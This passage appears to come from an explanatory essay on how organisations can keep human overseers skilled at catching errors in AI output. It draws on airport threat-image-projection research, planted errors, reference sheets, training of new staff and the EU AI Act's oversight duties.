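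In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the screeners' scores on these images with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners found the item in 79% of these tests. A screener whose score was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of finding the item, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%.

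Scores on planted images therefore give some indication of how well people detect real threats, but they overstate it, since screeners caught a larger share of planted images than of real items. The study can't show that planting images improves detection, because all the screeners saw them. Scores rose over the four years, but the screeners may just have learned to recognise the images.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which detection increased at airports that adopted the system, compared with airports that had not. Detection also improved in the paper's own laboratory experiments. In one, 81 people looked for rare letters among similar ones. Adding extra screens that always contained a target raised the share of other targets they found from 68.7% to 74.4%, with very few false alarms. Detection improved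 even without feedback on the extra screens, so the main cause was probably that targets seemed more common.

Other experiments suggest that planted targets mostly make people more willing to object. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) tested whether one reader who saw many planted targets could do better than the Australian practice of having two people read each mammogram. The participants were not radiologists and searched artificial images. When the targets were shapes resembling tumours, planting them raised both hits and false alarms, and participants could tell targets from non-targets about as well as before. Chen and Howe did not recommend a clinical trial. However, they compared planted targets with double reading, so planted targets could still help a person who works alone.

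*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried for missed rare targets, including a second searcher and forced slower responses. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, but they also increased false alarms. Chen and Howe report that the effect of a burst fades within a few dozen items, so a team should spread planted errors through the week instead of holding a monthly drill.

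It should also count how many correct outputs each person rejects, to tell greater skill from greater suspicion.

Managers should wait for enough data before judging individuals by these scores. Buser and colleagues found that the scores needed about 100 planted images per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. An overseer who sees two planted errors a week would need about a year to reach 100.

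### Do people learn to spot only the planted errors?

Becker and colleagues tested this risk by asking people to look for either of two letters, T and O. When all the planted targets were the same letter, people became better at finding that letter but no better at finding the other. Eye tracking in a later experiment showed that people looked first at shapes that resembled the letter they had seen planted most often, which may explain the difference.

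If every planted error is an extra zero, overseers may similarly get better at spotting figures that are ten times too high but still miss those that are ten times too low. A team can vary the size, direction and cause of the errors and copy mistakes the AI has actually made, but it can't plant a kind of error that nobody has thought of. Real errors may have more in common than the two letters, which shared no features, so practice on one kind of error might help somewhat with others.

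People can also sometimes tell that an error was planted. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) found that about one planted image in six looked artificial because the threat lay at an odd angle to everything around it. From a test with 83 screeners, the researchers estimated that removing this flaw would raise the share of missed threats only from 11.7% to 12.8%. Leaving out the simplest bags, which a terrorist would probably avoid, had a larger effect, lowering detection by about 10 percentage points.

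If someone plants an error in an AI-written report by changing 4,000 teachers to 40,000 on one line but leaves the salary bill alone, an overseer can notice the mismatch without estimating anything. It is more realistic to change an input, such as the city's population, and have the AI write the whole report again.

The team should also plant a few errors among the other 190 outputs, where nobody has asked for an estimate. If people catch 80% of the errors in the sample but only 20% of those elsewhere, they have the skill but don't use it unless asked.

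A planted staffing error could end up in a budget, whereas a fake bomb in airport screening exists only on the screener's display. The software must therefore restore the correct figure whether or not the overseer catches the error. Overseers also need to know that a figure can be wrong even if nobody planted an error in it. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who only ever see planted threats may assume a bag is safe once they learn that nothing was planted in it.

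### Reference sheets and visible inputs

A reference sheet makes estimating easier. One page could list the share of residents of primary-school age, the usual number of pupils per teacher and a few typical salaries. The evidence for this is indirect and comes from the news experiments, in which a suitable comparison helped readers detect altered numbers when they had it in front of them. A sheet takes a few hours to write and needs regular updating. An outdated figure would push everyone's estimates in the same direction, and the AI may have used the same source. People who always consult the sheet may never learn what is on it, so they should write down each quantity from memory before looking.

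The AI's report can also help if it includes the inputs and intermediate figures. If the AI mistakenly uses the population of a whole region, as in an earlier example, an official can see the 10 million directly instead of working back from the total.

Checking each part also exposes smaller errors. In the earlier model, the more precise overseer flags only 16% of doubled totals. Suppose they instead check four parts separately, with independent errors of 0.15 log units each, and object to any part that differs from their own estimate by a factor of more than about 2.4. The chance of a false alarm somewhere in a correct report stays at 4.6%, but they would notice a doubled input about 30% of the time, because their errors on the other three parts no longer affect the comparison.

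This takes little extra time, since a Fermi estimate needs the parts anyway. The overseer should still estimate them before seeing the AI's versions, to avoid anchoring. The method fails if the AI states figures it did not use, although software can at least check that they combine to produce the total. It also fails if the AI leaves something out, and a long list of steps can hide a serious mistake.

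### Staff who have never done the work

Samples and planted errors can maintain a skill, but a new employee may not have developed it yet. A senior official may know that a city of a million needs about 4,000 primary-school teachers because they once wrote dozens of staffing plans, whereas a junior colleague who has only approved the AI's plans has had no such practice. The experiment with programmers learning a new software library is consistent with this, since those with an AI assistant did worst on the questions about finding faults.

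The FAA considers it essential that pilots develop both the physical and mental skills of manual flying from the start of their training. On flights that carry extra pilots, some of the crew may get little practice, so the FAA asks airlines to make sure these pilots regularly take a turn at the controls. Junior staff who watch a senior colleague correct an AI's work may also get too little practice.

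An employer could have new staff write their first 30 plans unaided, compare each with the AI's version and explain the differences to a senior colleague. At seven extra hours per plan, this would take 210 hours per person, plus the senior colleague's time. Nobody knows whether 30 is too many or too few. Employers also have a reason to skimp on this training, because a trained employee can leave for a competitor that didn't pay for it.

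Trainees can still use AI. In the Turkish mathematics trial, an assistant that gave hints avoided the harm that an ordinary chatbot caused. A trainee could break an estimate into parts and work out a total, then ask the AI to criticise the reasoning.

### Is the skill worth keeping?

The daily sample is a poor way to find errors. It takes about 208 hours over 250 working days, and an overseer who catches 91% of the gross errors in it would find about 45 of the 1,000 that the AI makes in a year. Software that compares every figure with last year's could check all 200 outputs a day. Where a direct test exists, such as a payroll count or a machine-checked proof, it will usually work better than any estimate. A team with good tests for everything it handles could reasonably let its estimation skill lapse.

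Better AI strengthens this argument, because fewer errors may get through even if overseers become much worse at catching them. In the earlier model, the more precise overseer missed 18 of 200 tenfold errors in 10,000 outputs. If the AI improves until it makes only ten such errors, and the overseer's skill declines until they catch 37%, they will miss about six. The World Economic Forum article contends, by contrast, that the risk to oversight rises with AI's capability, because people get less practice.

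The strongest reason to keep the skill is that automatic checks need someone who knows what is plausible. If a city absorbs its suburbs, a rule based on last year's figures will reject correct totals until a person changes it. A new kind of question has no earlier figure to compare with. A check that reads the same faulty file as the AI will repeat the AI's mistake. Once everyone who can estimate has retired, nobody is left to train the next group.

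A team could meet these needs without every overseer being a good estimator. It could give all the practice to two people, who would set the limits for the automatic checks and investigate the alarms. Each would make about five estimates a day instead of two. If the AI became very reliable, they would depend heavily on planted errors. With one gross error in 1,000 outputs, a random sample of ten a day would contain one only every 100 working days on average.

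### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14(1) of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in INNOQ's *Article 14*, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to override the system. Article 26(2) requires organisations using such a system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

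The Act goes further for systems that identify people from biometric data, where nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. *EU AI Act human oversight* stresses that the second person can't simply countersign the first person's decision. Some uses in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum are exempt.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act, and the changes took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products.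 A forecast of how many teachers a city needs would probably not count as high-risk.

Neither article requires overseers to show that they can do any of the work unaided. Someone can be aware of automation bias and still not know whether a city needs 4,000 teachers or 40,000. An employer could treat estimation as part of the "competence" that Article 26(2) requires, but the Act does not set a test for it.

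Aviation comes closer to testing unaided ability. US airline pilots must perform certain manoeuvres by hand in training, including a take-off with a simulated engine failure. The World Economic Forum article proposes that AI rules likewise require overseers to show they can override a system.

A fair test would need many questions. By the formula Buser and colleagues used, a test with 20 planted images would have had a reliability of about 0.33, below the 0.8 they recommend for decisions about individuals. A test of estimation could probably be shorter, because the size of each error gives more information than a hit or a miss.
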